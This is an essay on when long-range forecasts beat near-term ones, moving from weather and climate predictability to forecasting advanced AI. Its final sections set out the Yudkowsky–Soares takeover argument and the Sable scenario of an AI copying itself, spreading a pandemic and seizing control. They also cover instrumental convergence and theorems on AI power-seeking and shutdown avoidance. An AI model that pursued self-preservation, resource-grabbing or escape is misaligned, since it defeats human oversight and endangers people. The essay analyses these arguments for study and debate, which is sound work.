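# When Long-Range Forecasts About Advanced AI Are More Reliable Than Near-Term Ones

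## Why climate can be predicted when weather cannot

Forecasts usually get worse the further ahead they reach, but some questions about the distant future are easier to answer than questions about the near future. In the standard example, from meteorology, nobody can say whether it will rain in Chicago on a given day two months from now, but climate scientists can say with confidence that the planet will warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubles. Some writers think artificial intelligence (AI) is similar, in that its eventual outcome is easier to predict than the next few years. Judging that idea requires knowing what makes climate predictable, and meteorologists worked out much of the answer in the 1960s and 1970s.

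The rain forecast and the warming forecast differ in what they predict and in the information they rely on. Climate.gov's *Why should I trust scientists’ climate projections for 50 or 100 years* compares the exact high temperature in Chicago on 15 August 2035 with the average August high there over the 2030s. The exact high depends on the state of the atmosphere shortly beforehand, while the average depends on things that barely change from day to day, such as the Earth's orbit, the position of the mountains and the make-up of the air.

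### How small errors grow

The state of the atmosphere is its wind, temperature, humidity and pressure everywhere at one instant. A computer model approximates the state with a long list of numbers. Brayshaw (2018), in *Weather, Climate and the Nature of Predictability*, puts a typical list at more than a million, since the model needs several quantities at every point of a three-dimensional grid. To make a weather forecast, a meteorologist estimates the present state from observations and uses the laws of physics to calculate how it will change. The forecast's lead time is the time between when it is made and the moment it describes.

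The atmosphere is chaotic, so two nearly identical states will eventually become very different. Instruments can't measure the atmosphere perfectly, so every forecast starts with a small error. Researchers estimate how fast this error grows by running a model twice from slightly different starting states and comparing the results. Edward Lorenz (1975) collected the estimates then available in *Climatic Predictability*. Small errors doubled about every four days in the early, very simple models, and generally every two to four days in the larger models that followed.

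An error that doubles every three days becomes 128 times as large in three weeks. At that rate, an error of a tenth of a degree would grow to almost thirteen degrees. In practice the growth slows before that, because errors level off at the size one would get by picking a realistic weather map at random. Meteorologists say that a forecast at this point has no skill, meaning it does no better than a baseline that ignores the present state of the atmosphere.

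Better instruments help only a little, because halving the starting error extends the forecast by just one doubling time. Lorenz thought the limit was absolute because weather includes motions far too small for the models to represent. Errors in these motions reach full size within a fraction of a day, and the small motions then disturb the large ones. After a day or so, the forecast is off by about one degree in temperature and one metre per second in wind, even if it began with the large patterns exactly right. From there the errors double every three days as before. Lorenz concluded that day-to-day forecasting has a limit of "a few weeks".

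The usual estimate of how far ahead weather can be predicted is now about two weeks. In *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019), Zhang, Sun and colleagues ran the European weather centre's operational model for 20 days from six starting dates, with ten slightly different versions of each start. The differences matched the real uncertainty about the present state in one set of runs and were a tenth as large in another, which is probably better than observers will ever manage. Useful forecasts for the middle latitudes now reach about ten days, and reducing the initial uncertainty tenfold added up to five more. That fits the rate at which errors double quite well. *Predictability in a changing climate* (DelSole and Tippett, 2017) cites a newer doubling time of about 1.8 days, and at that rate a tenfold smaller initial error adds about six days.

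In one case from the experiment, a forecast started 15 days ahead missed a severe cold spell in northern Europe in early January 2016. A second run, whose starting conditions differed from the first's by only a tenth of present-day uncertainty, predicted slightly mild weather in northern Europe and extreme cold over most of the United States, where temperatures in fact stayed normal or a little above.

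Some recent work puts the limit much further out. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) adjusted the starting states for GraphCast, an AI weather model, until its forecasts matched the recorded weather of 2020 as closely as possible. Forecasts from the adjusted states kept some skill for at least 33 days. No forecaster could have made those adjustments at the time, because they depended on knowing the later weather. Some of them also seem to have corrected faults in GraphCast itself, since the adjusted states cut GraphCast's ten-day error by 86% but improved a different AI model's forecasts by at most 21%.

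Limits estimated with AI models also call for caution because the models can miss the very fast growth of tiny errors. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, traced this flaw to training data that leave out the small, quick motions responsible for that growth. They compared versions of the Pangu-Weather model that use daily and hourly steps. The hourly version came close to reproducing the fast growth, and its useful lead time was 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 for the daily version. GraphCast uses six-hour steps on a coarse grid, so a good deal of its 33-day limit may come from what its training data leave out. Even if the figure holds for the real atmosphere, it is well short of two months.

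### What is left when the details are gone

Chaos makes it impossible to say which state the system will be in. It does not make it impossible to say which states are common and which are rare. The simplest illustration is a model with three variables that Lorenz published in 1963:

dX/dt = α(Y − X)

dY/dt = X(β − U) − Y

dU/dt = XY − γU

Brayshaw sets α = 10, β = 28 and γ = 8/3 and supposes that an observer measures X as 4 and U as 30, each to within 1, and cannot measure Y. Many paths are consistent with those readings, and they are soon about 30 apart in both X and U, which is most of either variable's range, so the observer can no longer tell where the system is. But the paths all keep to the same figure, a pair of lobes, and would do so from other starting points too. This figure is the system's attractor, meaning a state or set of states that the system moves towards from many starting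 points and then stays near.

A forcing is an outside condition that pushes a system's long-run behaviour one way. Adding a small constant forcing to the equations shifts the attractor, and with it the share of time that U spends at each value. An observer who knows the size of the forcing can calculate that shift without knowing where the system started, though this does not help them predict any single path. Carbon dioxide acts as a forcing on the climate. It changes the odds of hot and cold days but does not help predict which days will be hot.

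### Lorenz's two kinds of prediction

Lorenz's 1975 paper distinguished two kinds of climate prediction. He defined climate as the statistics of all the states the atmosphere passes through during a long but finite span of time. A prediction of the first kind is about how those statistics will change as the span moves forward, such as whether next winter will be colder than normal or the next century colder than this one. A prediction of the second kind is about how the statistics would change if outside conditions were different, and his example was a doubling of carbon dioxide. Such predictions, he wrote, are "not directly concerned with the chronological order in which atmospheric states occur".

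Later writers also count ordinary weather forecasts as the first kind. They call this kind initial-value predictability, meaning what one can forecast from the present state. They call the second kind boundary-value predictability, or forced predictability, meaning what one can forecast about long-run statistics from known or assumed outside conditions.

Lorenz pointed out that an answer to the carbon dioxide question counts as a first-kind prediction only if the forecaster also predicts that carbon dioxide will double. Otherwise it is a conditional forecast, which covers what happens if a stated condition holds but not whether it will hold. Suppose a scientist is 95% sure that doubling would bring a certain amount of warming, and 60% sure that the doubling will happen this century. Multiplying the two makes the scientist only 57% sure that both will happen, and no improvement in the climate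 model can raise that figure above 60%.

The missing 40% comes from outside the physics. Palmer (2006) notes in *Predictability of weather and climate* that future carbon dioxide depends on things like which countries sign climate agreements. A forecaster who assumes the wrong forcing will get the wrong climate, however good the model. Lorenz treated the second kind of prediction as something of a fallback. He thought people want to know how the next century will differ from the present one, but "might have to settle" for the conditional answer because they lack the skill to give an unconditional one.

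### Measuring both kinds together

DelSole and Tippett's paper gives a way to measure the two kinds on one scale. It defines an outcome as unpredictable from a set of observations if those observations don't change the outcome's probabilities. A fair coin toss is therefore unpredictable, they argue, even though anyone can correctly forecast a 50% chance of heads, because nothing one can normally observe before the toss changes that probability.

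To apply this to a changing climate one needs three probability distributions. Let t be the present and τ the lead time. Then:

- *f* is the forecast distribution for time t + τ, which makes use of today's observations;
- *c*(t + τ) is the climate expected at that future time, which takes in the changes in forcing but makes no use of today's observations;
- *c*(t) is today's climate.

The gap between *f* and *c*(t + τ) is what the forecaster gains from knowing the present state. The gap between *c*(t + τ) and *c*(t) is what the forcing contributes. DelSole and Tippett measure each gap by relative entropy, a standard quantity from information theory: the average of the logarithm of the ratio between two distributions, which is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. Because log(*f*/*c*(t)) equals log(*f*/*c*(t + τ)) plus log(*c*(t + τ)/*c*(t)), the two gaps add up exactly once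 one averages over all the observations that might have come in:

total climate predictability = initial-value part + forced part

They prove that the initial-value part can never grow with lead time if the past affects the future only through the present state. The forced part, however, grows if the forcing continues, because the future climate moves further and further from today's.

They illustrate this with a model that one can solve by hand. Each new value is 0.6 times the last one, plus a random shock, plus a forcing that is constant until time zero and then grows by about a tenth with each step. Working through their formulas with the parameter values they chose gives these results, in natural-log units:

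| Lead time (steps) | Initial-value part | Forced part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.223 | 0.004 | 0.227 |
| 2 | 0.069 | 0.026 | 0.095 |
| 3 | 0.024 | 0.087 | 0.111 |
| 4 | 0.008 | 0.207 | 0.215 |
| 6 | 0.001 | 0.721 | 0.722 |

By step four, knowing the present state barely helps the forecast, and the total is nearly back to its level at step one. By step six, the total is three times as high.

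The total in the last column measures how much a forecaster can add to a description of today's climate. It does not measure how narrow the range of possible outcomes is. In this model, that range widens with every step. A forecaster at step six is therefore less sure of the exact value than one at step one, but has much better grounds for saying that it will differ from today's.

Branstator and Teng (2010), in *Two Limits of Initial-value Decadal Predictability in a CGCM*, had already made a similar comparison for the temperature of the top 300 metres of the ocean in a full climate model. They started 40 runs from the same ocean, land and sea ice, with slightly different atmospheres, and continued them for 62 years. Greenhouse gases kept rising in these runs, while in a second set of 40 the forcing stayed at its level for the year 2000. For the world ocean as a whole, the forcing began to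 provide more information than the starting state at year seven, and by about year twelve the starting state made no detectable difference. Branstator and Teng concluded that in this model, forecasting the upper ocean more than about ten years ahead depends on getting the forcing right, and knowing today's ocean more accurately no longer helps.

These figures come from one model, and Branstator and Teng warn against reading them as facts about nature. In that model, the crossover came between year four and year nine, depending on the ocean basin. It came at about the same time in both sets of runs because the ocean's response over the first ten years hardly differed between them. The crossover can come much sooner for other quantities. *A Framework to Determine the Limits of Achievable Skill*, which covers near-surface temperatures, finds that a good starting state helps mainly in the first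 two years.

Reichler and Roads (2003), in *The role of boundary and initial conditions for dynamical seasonal predictability*, ran an atmospheric model with different combinations of starting states and surface conditions, mainly sea temperatures. The effect of the surface conditions became detectable after ten days, and over the Northern Hemisphere it matched the effect of the starting state after roughly four weeks. Whether sea temperature counts as an outside condition depends on the lead time. It changes so little over a month that a forecast of next month's weather can treat it as nearly fixed, but a forecast of the climate of the 2040s has to predict it. Reichler and Roads gave their model the observed sea temperatures, which a real forecaster would have had to predict.

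### Why the middle can be hardest

In Branstator and Teng's runs, the total information started high, fell until about year six or seven, and then rose. Forecasting is difficult near the low point because knowing the present state no longer helps much, and the forcing has not yet changed the climate enough for the change to stand out against ordinary swings. A forecast for those years needs good information about both the present ocean and the future forcing, but gains little from either.

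Lorenz had noticed a related difficulty. Slow-moving parts of the climate, such as sea temperatures, let a forecaster see further ahead than the two-week limit on weather would suggest. The same slow swings also get in the way of measuring the effect of a forcing, because a warm decade might be due to carbon dioxide or might just be a warm decade. To separate the two one has to average over a period longer than the swings themselves. He drew the conclusion, which he called "perhaps unexpected", that the more predictable the climate is in the first sense, the harder it is to predict in the second. (He also allowed that some systems have several possible climates under the same forcing, in which case chance may decide which one prevails.)

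### The proposed transfer to AI

The argument about AI applies this distinction to technology. Near-term developments correspond to weather: what the next model will be able to do, which company will build it, and when someone will reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all, or nearly all, intellectual tasks at least as well as people. These depend on present details that nobody can observe well, such as which research ideas will work, and a small difference now could shift a date by years. Eventual outcomes correspond to climate, such as who or what ends up in control once there is superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The proposal is that a few lasting pressures, above all competition between companies and between countries, act as the forcing and push towards much the same outcome whichever company gets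 there first and whenever it does. On this view, a forecaster could be badly wrong about the next three years and still be right about the eventual outcome. Like the forecast about carbon dioxide, this one would be conditional, since it assumes that the pressures continue. It also has weaker support, because climate scientists can measure their forcing and calculate its effect from physics, while the strength and direction of the pressures on AI are still disputed.

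## What it takes for a later forecast to be more certain than an earlier one

A climate scientist who knows the forcing can say more about how the future will differ from today the further ahead they look, but the range of temperatures they think possible doesn't narrow. So a forecast can be good in two ways. Certainty is how narrow a range of outcomes a well-informed forecaster still thinks possible. Skill, as in weather forecasting, is how much better a forecast does than a baseline that ignores the present state. People who think the eventual outcome of AI is easier to predict than the next few years are usually claiming greater certainty, so they need a reason why the range of outcomes would narrow with time.

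### Certainty without skill, and skill without certainty

Nobody can predict the weather a year from today in detail, but DelSole and Tippett point out that the season will be the same, which alone limits the temperature to a certain range. A forecaster in Chicago can be almost sure that next 15 July will be above freezing, but this forecast has no skill because anyone with a calendar could make it. A gambler who has found a worn roulette wheel has skill but little certainty. If the ball lands on 17 twice as often as it should, the gambler can beat the casino's odds, but about 95% of spins will still land on another number.

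A simple equation connects the two. Suppose one scores forecasters by logarithmic loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability they gave to whatever then happened. The loss is zero for a forecaster who gave it 100%, and it grows as the probability gets smaller. Catt (2026), in *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction*, starts from a result that he credits to DelSole: knowing the present can reduce the average loss by at most the mutual information between the present and the outcome. Mutual information is how much, on average, observing one thing reveals about another, and it is the same quantity as the initial-value part of predictability. For the best possible forecaster, then:

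uncertainty left = spread of the baseline − information from the present

A forecast for a later date can be more certain than one for an earlier date if the baseline is narrower at the later date, or if we can infer more about that date from the present.

### Asking the same question about both dates

A fair comparison between a near forecast and a distant one keeps the wording, precision and scoring the same and changes only the date. "AI will have changed the economy by 2100" is more likely to come true than "this company will have the best model next March" because hardly anything that could happen would count against it, not because 2100 is easier to foresee. Predicting which company will have the best model in March 2100 would be hopeless, and predicting that AI will change the economy at all next year would be about as safe as making that prediction for 2100.

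Forecasts that something will happen "by" a given date need particular care. Anything that happens by 2040 has also happened by 2100, so a later deadline can raise the probability but never lower it, however little the forecaster knows.

Comparing different kinds of questions can also mislead people who study real forecasts. In *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, the pseudonymous writer niplav studied forecasts from Metaculus and PredictionBook, two websites where people post probabilities. On both sites, forecasts about the same question were more accurate when people made them closer to the date it was resolved. When niplav compared short-range questions with different, long-range ones, the result was unclear for Metaculus, and forecasts on the short-range questions were no more accurate on PredictionBook. That could happen if people tend to ask easier questions about distant dates.

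### Why knowledge of the present fades

DelSole and Tippett's rule that the initial-value part never grows with lead time is a case of a more general theorem, the data-processing inequality. It applies to Markov systems, in which the past affects the future only through the present state. If S₀ is the complete state today, S₁ the state in one year and S₁₀ the state in ten years, then:

information that S₀ carries about S₁₀ ≤ information that S₀ carries about S₁

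Anything about today that affects year ten must first leave a trace in year one. If the trace disappears, no later step can bring it back. *Quantum information theory* states that "once information has been lost, it is gone forever".

For example, suppose a switch has a 10% chance of flipping each year. If it is on today, the chance that it will be on is 90% in one year, 82% in two years and 55% in ten. Someone who hadn't seen the switch could only say 50%. Seeing it today gives 0.53 bits of information about its state in one year, 0.32 bits about its state in two years and 0.008 bits about its state in ten, where one bit would settle the question.

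*Time and Knowability in Evolutionary Processes* (Sober and Steel, 2013) shows that this decline goes all the way to zero, exponentially fast, if the chances of moving between states stay constant, the system can get from any state to any other, and it doesn't run in a fixed cycle. The paper is about how much we can learn about ancestors from living species, but mutual information is the same in both directions, so the result also applies to forecasts.

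Certainty can still rise over time. It doesn't for this switch because the switch spends half its time in each position, so the baseline never gets narrower. But a switch that turned off easily and rarely came back on would almost always be off after a few years. In general, uncertainty about a Markov system with a fixed number of states can fall from some starting points unless states that all start out equally likely stay equally likely. A forecaster who expects the long run to be more certain therefore needs a system that favours some states over others.

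### When a single feature gets easier to predict

The theorem covers the complete state of a system, but most forecasts are about one feature of that state. Suppose astronomers discover an asteroid that will hit the Earth in ten years. The discovery doesn't help forecast next year's readings from an earthquake sensor near the impact site, but it greatly helps forecast the reading on the day of impact. The sensor's reading is now easier to predict ten years ahead than one year ahead. This is consistent with the theorem because next year's complete state includes the asteroid's position, even though the sensor can't register it yet.

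Sober and Steel make the same point about ancestry when they call the inequality "chain internal". A recent ancestor might have two living descendants, while a much older one has a hundred, including those two. We may learn more about the older ancestor from the hundred than about the recent one from the two, because most of the hundred lines of descent never passed through the recent ancestor.

Catt gives a worked example with a monthly series in which each value depends on the previous month, the same month a year earlier, and chance. The forecaster sees only the latest value. That value explains about 24% of the variation one month ahead, less than 0.1% six months ahead, and 62% twelve months ahead (shares calculated from Catt's figures). The share then falls to 39% at two years and 23% at three. The baseline uncertainty is the same every month, so the forecast is more certain at twelve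 months than at one. A forecaster who knew the last thirteen values would have the complete state, and their information about the future state as a whole could only fall with time.

The inequality also implies that if today's facts provide a lot of information about 2100, they must provide at least as much about the complete state of the world in 2050. Astronomers who expect an asteroid impact in ten years, for example, can predict where the asteroid will be next year. Someone who draws a conclusion about 2100 from the details of current AI systems should likewise be able to name something observers could look for before then, though it may be hard to measure. This requirement is weaker for someone who thinks nearly every starting point leads to the same outcome, because their forecast doesn't rely on the details of the present.

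### Systems that settle down

A pendulum with friction ends up hanging straight down wherever it starts. Suppose the size of its swing halves every minute. An observer who knows only that it now swings no more than ten degrees to either side can predict that in ten minutes it will be within about a hundredth of a degree of vertical. Mathematicians call this contraction, because paths from different starting points move closer together, whereas in the atmosphere they move apart.

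An observer who measures the pendulum's angle precisely but has its timing slightly wrong will forecast its position well for the first few swings. The forecasts are worst in the middle, when the observer has lost track of whether the pendulum is on the left or the right, and become accurate again as it comes to rest.

Looking at the pendulum doesn't help predict where it will end up, since anyone who knows about friction will make the same forecast. Its long-run distribution is a single point. *Week 9*, a set of course notes on predictability, uses this kind of system as an example of when the long-run distribution makes a terrible baseline.

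Most real systems also get knocked about as they settle. In DelSole and Tippett's simple model, with steady forcing and shocks that have a standard deviation of 1, the variance *V* of the forecaster's uncertainty changes like this:

*V*(next step) = 0.36 × *V*(now) + 1

The factor 0.36 is the square of 0.6, the share of each value that carries over to the next. Whatever its starting value, *V* moves towards 1.56, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 1.25. If the forecaster knows the present value only to within a standard deviation of 5, the next four forecasts have standard deviations of 3.2, 2.1, 1.6 and 1.4, so they become more certain. If the forecaster knows the present value exactly, the standard deviation rises from 1.0 for the first forecast towards 1.25. In this model, later forecasts are more certain only when the standard deviation of the forecaster's estimate of the present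 value is greater than 1.25.

Someone who argues that competition pushes all AI developers towards the same outcome is proposing a contraction, meaning that differences between developers shrink over time. This makes a later forecast more certain than an earlier one only if the pull towards that outcome is strong and the shocks are small. Certainty increases most when the forecaster is very unsure where things stand today.

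### Events that will happen at an unknown date

An event with an uncertain date can also be easier to forecast far ahead. Take an event with a half-life of ten years, meaning that if it hasn't happened yet, it has a 50% chance of happening in the next ten years, whenever one asks. The probability that it has happened after *t* years is:

*p* = 1 − 2^(−*t*/10)

Forecasters often measure error by squaring the gap between the probability they gave and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. An ideal forecaster gives the true probability *p* and can expect a squared error of *p*(1 − *p*).

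| Lead time | Chance the event has happened | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.02% | 0.0002 |
| 1 year | 7% | 0.06 |
| 10 years | 50% | 0.25 |
| 20 years | 75% | 0.19 |
| 50 years | 97% | 0.03 |

Whether a later forecast is more certain than an earlier one depends on which two dates are compared. On the same question, the 50-year forecast is more certain than the one-year forecast, but the ten-year forecast is the least certain of all, and "not tomorrow" is the most certain of the four. The long-range forecast doesn't overtake the one-year forecast until year 39, and it takes about 124 years to match the forecast for tomorrow.

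In this example, knowing the present still helps less with longer forecasts, as the theorem requires. Suppose we don't know whether the event has already happened. Finding out matters a great deal for the one-year forecast, because the probability that the event will have happened by then is 100% if it already has and 7% if it hasn't. At 50 years the probabilities are 100% and 97%, so finding out hardly changes the forecast.

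The example assumes that the event can't be undone, so "has happened" is an absorbing state, one that a system cannot leave. It also assumes that the event is certain to happen eventually and that the forecaster has the right half-life, both of which are hard to know about something that has never happened before.

Even under these assumptions, the date remains uncertain. The event has a 25% chance of happening within about four years and a 25% chance of taking more than twenty. If ten years pass without it, the forecaster still can't predict the date any more precisely, because the remaining wait has the same half-life as before.

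### Trends that outgrow the noise

Suppose the climate warms by 0.02 degrees a year, and each year's temperature also varies randomly around the trend with a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees. The difference between two years then has a standard deviation of about 0.14 degrees, since both years vary. The trend adds just 0.02 degrees by next year, so the chance that next year is warmer than this one is only 56%. That chance rises to 92% for the year ten years from now, and to 99.999% for the year 30 years from now.

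This assumes that the forecaster doesn't yet know how this year will turn out. Knowing that would change the near forecast much more than the distant one. If this year has been unusually hot, at 0.2 degrees above the trend, the chance that next year will be warmer drops to about 4%, but the chance that the year 30 years from now will be warmer is still above 99.99%.

The trend makes forecasts about later years more certain only when they compare a year with a fixed starting point, because it keeps adding to the difference between them. The exact temperature in 30 years is no more certain than next year's, since both vary by 0.1 degrees around the trend. Predicting whether a year will be warmer than the one before it also gets no easier. The chance is 56% both for next year and for a pair of years at the end of the century.

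It also matters whether the shocks last. In the example, a hot year has no effect on the next one. If each year's shock were permanent, the shocks would add up, and after *n* years their total would have a standard deviation of 0.1 × √*n*. The trend would still eventually outgrow the shocks, since it grows in proportion to *n*, but this would take much longer. The chance that the year 30 years on is warmer than this one would be 86%, and reaching 99.999% would take about 450 years. Shocks to technology often last. A new law or the collapse of a leading company can change the course of later development, so a steady trend in AI would justify less confidence than the same trend in a climate where the noise averages out.

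### Averages and broader categories

Averaging helps because independent ups and downs cancel. With the same 0.02-degree trend and independent yearly noise, next year has only a 56% chance of being warmer than this year, but the next decade is almost sure to be warmer on average than this one. The next decade is still fairly near, though, and averaging can help at any range, so it doesn't by itself favour distant forecasts.

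In the half-life example, ten years is the worst lead time for forecasting whether a single event will have happened. With a thousand independent events, however, the forecaster can expect about 500 to have happened by then, give or take 16. The arrival of AGI is a single event, so a forecast of it can't rely on averaging over many events.

A forecaster can also gain certainty by using broader categories, without knowing anything more. For example, a prediction that a die will land on four has a one in six chance of being right. The chance rises to five in six if the prediction is only that the die won't land on six, because that covers five outcomes. *Bootstrap Methods for the Empirical Study of Decision-Making and Information Flows* (2013) gives the general rule that merging outcomes into coarser groups doesn't, on average, increase the mutual information with anything else.

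Sometimes people need to know the broad category rather than the exact outcome. A town deciding whether to build a sea wall needs to know whether the sea will flood it much more than exactly how high the water will rise. A broad question differs from a vague one because people can agree afterwards on the answer. But a forecaster who is surer about whether people will control the most capable AI systems in 2100 than about whether they will in 2030 still needs to explain what narrows the possibilities between those dates.

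### Knowing what will happen without knowing when

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, jokes that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. The joke is a play on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Yudkowsky's point is that even if the joke were exactly true, nobody could use it to date the disaster, because nobody knows the current minimum. Suppose the cleverest person willing to destroy the world has an IQ of 150. If the minimum today is 155, the world has seven and a half years left. If it is 200, the world has 75 years, a tenfold difference even though the direction and speed of the decline are known.

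He used the joke when criticising the roboticist Hans Moravec, who predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive around 2010. Moravec predicted the growth of computing power to within about two years. But the arrival date also depended on how quickly researchers would learn to build AI and how much computing power they would need at each stage of their knowledge, and he had no good way to estimate either.

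Mathematicians have also had trouble predicting dates. In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, Gasarch (2026) looks back at his guesses about when someone would prove the Unique Games Conjecture, which says that even approximate answers to certain problems are hard to compute. In 2006 he expected a proof by 2011, which was wrong, and in 2016 he expected one by 2026, which was right. In January 2026 he thought it would take another 10 to 20 years, but AI produced the proof about seven months later. He notes that this last forecast, "by 2046", was literally correct. Meeting such a generous deadline is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster can judge timing.

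An advance in AI may come without even a day's notice. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described a dinner at which someone asked whether AI was still several years from proving the hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Aaronson told them not to be so sure. He woke up the next morning to the news that AI had proved it.

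Experts who agree on the answer to a question, and have seen much the same evidence, can still disagree completely about when it will be proved. The P versus NP problem asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Lance Fortnow, another computer scientist, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends. Checking a proposed group is quick, but nobody knows how to find one significantly faster than by trying every group. Fortnow and Aaronson both believe that P does not equal NP, which would mean that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check.

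On 25 November, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he felt "for the first time ever" that a proof of this was "not far". AI had just settled several related questions. One was the value of the matrix multiplication exponent, ω, which describes how quickly the work of multiplying two grids of numbers grows with their size. OpenAI's AI proved that ω is exactly 9/4. Aaronson had never expected proving that ω is greater than 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP.

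Fortnow was impressed by the recent results too. In *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), on Computational Complexity, the blog he writes with Gasarch, he called an AI proof of the algebraic version of P ≠ NP the year's most important result in the field. Earlier that month, in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he had said he'd given up predicting what AI would prove next. But on 3 December, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), he still wrote of P ≠ NP, "I won't see a proof in my lifetime by man or machine". He compares using language models on the problem to getting cavemen to cooperate on a trip to the moon. A proof would have to show that every possible efficient method fails, and Fortnow thinks nobody understands computation well enough to do this.

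A reader called Patrick replied that AI may soon do hundreds of years' worth of mathematics in months, so ruling out a proof in one lifetime is like saying that centuries of human work wouldn't produce one. This objection is strong if the problem mainly needs more effort, but weaker if Fortnow is right that it needs new techniques that AI won't find on its own. The disagreement is about when a proof will come, so neither side has to change its mind about whether P equals NP.

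Whether P equals NP has the same answer today as it will in 2100. That answer isn't settling down or following a trend, so it doesn't become more certain at longer lead times, and only the discovery of a proof would happen at a particular time. Who will be in control after superintelligence, by contrast, is a question about a changing world, and the answer may depend on things that haven't happened yet.

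Agreement among experts doesn't guarantee a timeless answer either. Over the decades, Aaronson often heard colleagues express extreme confidence that ω was exactly 2. He was sceptical because he saw no strong argument for that, though he had no strong argument that it was larger.

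## Predicting that a stronger optimizer wins without predicting its moves

A beginner playing chess against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human player, can't predict its next move but can be almost certain of losing. Yudkowsky thinks people could likewise predict that they would lose a conflict with a superintelligence without being able to predict how. This is the best-known argument that the eventual outcome of AI is easier to predict than the next few years.

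### Why the winner is easier to predict than the moves

Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence* illustrates this with the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Yudkowsky plays too badly to tell which moves Kasparov would choose and which an ordinary grandmaster would, so he would guess the same move for either. But because he believes Kasparov is the better player, he can still make the testable prediction that Kasparov will win the game.

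Suppose the beginner had a 50% chance of guessing each of Stockfish's moves, which is generous. The chance of guessing all 40 moves of a game would be about one in a trillion. Predicting the winner only requires knowing the gap in strength. Chess players measure strength by ratings, and the rating system has a formula for a player's expected score, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

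Here *D* is the player's rating minus the opponent's. A player 400 points ahead can expect to score 91%, one 800 ahead 99%, and one 1,200 ahead 99.9%.

The long-range forecast is more reliable even when we ask the same question at both times, instead of comparing a guess about a move with a guess about the winner. It is hard to predict who will be ahead after five moves of a chess game, because a beginner who has memorised an opening may still be level. Predicting who will be ahead after 40 moves is easy, because the stronger player's small gains add up until they outweigh short-term fluctuations, and a checkmate is final.

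The forecast depends on Stockfish being built to win, the rules staying the same, and both sides starting with the same pieces. If Stockfish had only its king and pawns, a decent club player would beat it. With a full set of pieces against an equally strong program, it would usually draw.

### From chess to superintelligence

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, apply this reasoning to AI in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They divide forecasts into hard calls and easy calls. When someone will build superintelligence is a hard call, and so is how it would defeat humanity. They think it is an easy call that someone will build it if nobody stops them, and that humanity would then lose. The argument has five steps:

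1. Someone will eventually build superintelligence, unless governments prevent it.
2. Training an AI to succeed at difficult tasks makes it act as though it has goals.
3. Those goals will differ from the ones its developers intended, and won't include keeping people alive.
4. Almost any goals will give it reasons to gain resources and to stop people from interfering.
5. If it comes into conflict with humanity, it will win.

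The journalist Jakub Kraus reviews the reasoning behind these steps in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025). For the first, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that companies are trying to build superintelligence, that AI could speed up the research, and that no law of physics rules it out. For the second, they note that any successful chess program will protect its queen because that helps it win. They call this "wanting" to win, without meaning that the program has feelings. They support the third with an analogy to evolution, which favoured people who survived and reproduced but left them craving ice cream. For the fifth, they compare humanity to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army.

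The book also tells a story in which an AI called Sable steals a copy of itself, starts a pandemic and takes over the world. Yudkowsky and Soares don't offer this as a forecast. In *One Extinction Scenario*, a page on the book's website, they explain that a story can be very unlikely even if each turn in it is plausible. A story with 20 turns, each 80% likely, has about a 1% chance of coming true. They think the outcome is more predictable than the route because "many paths lead to the same destination".

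Having many routes to victory makes step five more likely, because the AI can fail at one and try another. It raises the probability of the conclusion less, because the conclusion depends on all five steps. If each step is 90% likely given the ones before it, the conclusion is 59% likely. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky once told the newspaper columnist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of dying because of AI. Reaching that figure with this argument would require being 99.9% sure of every step.

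Yudkowsky and Soares might reject this way of adding things up. In a 2024 discussion of MIRI's work, one commenter understood Soares to be relying on several separate routes to disaster, so that if one argument failed, others would still hold, but didn't know what those routes were.

### Why different goals could lead to similar actions

Step four relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that most goals give an AI the same reasons to gain resources and avoid shutdown. An AI trying to cure a disease and an AI trying to make money would both do better with more computers and fail if someone switched them off. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this idea in papers from 2008 and 2012.

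Alex Turner and colleagues proved a mathematical version of it in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They modelled an agent that moves between a limited number of states, each of which gives it some reward. The agent knows what its actions will do and always chooses the best one.

In a simple example, the agent can either shut down for good or stay on and settle permanently in one of nine other states. It cares only about its reward in the long run. If we choose the ten rewards at random, in the same way for each state, every state has the same chance of being the best. Shutting down is therefore the best choice 10% of the time, and staying on is best 90% of the time. With *k* other states to settle in:

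chance that staying on is best = *k* / (*k* + 1)

The general theorem starts with any set of rewards, not just random ones, and considers every way of swapping them between states. Suppose one action leaves the agent with a copy of every long-run option that a second action would, plus some extra ones. Then, for an agent that cares enough about the long run, at least as many of the swapped versions favour the first action as favour the second. Turner and colleagues similarly define power as how well the agent could do from a given state, averaged over many possible goals.

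Real AI systems don't always choose the best action, so Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the result in 2022 to many imperfect ways of making decisions. The extension applies when changing an agent's settings can redirect it towards different outcomes. Neither theorem gives the probability that training will produce any particular goal. Both compare possible goals by swapping them around, whereas developers choose training data and rewards to make some goals more likely than others.

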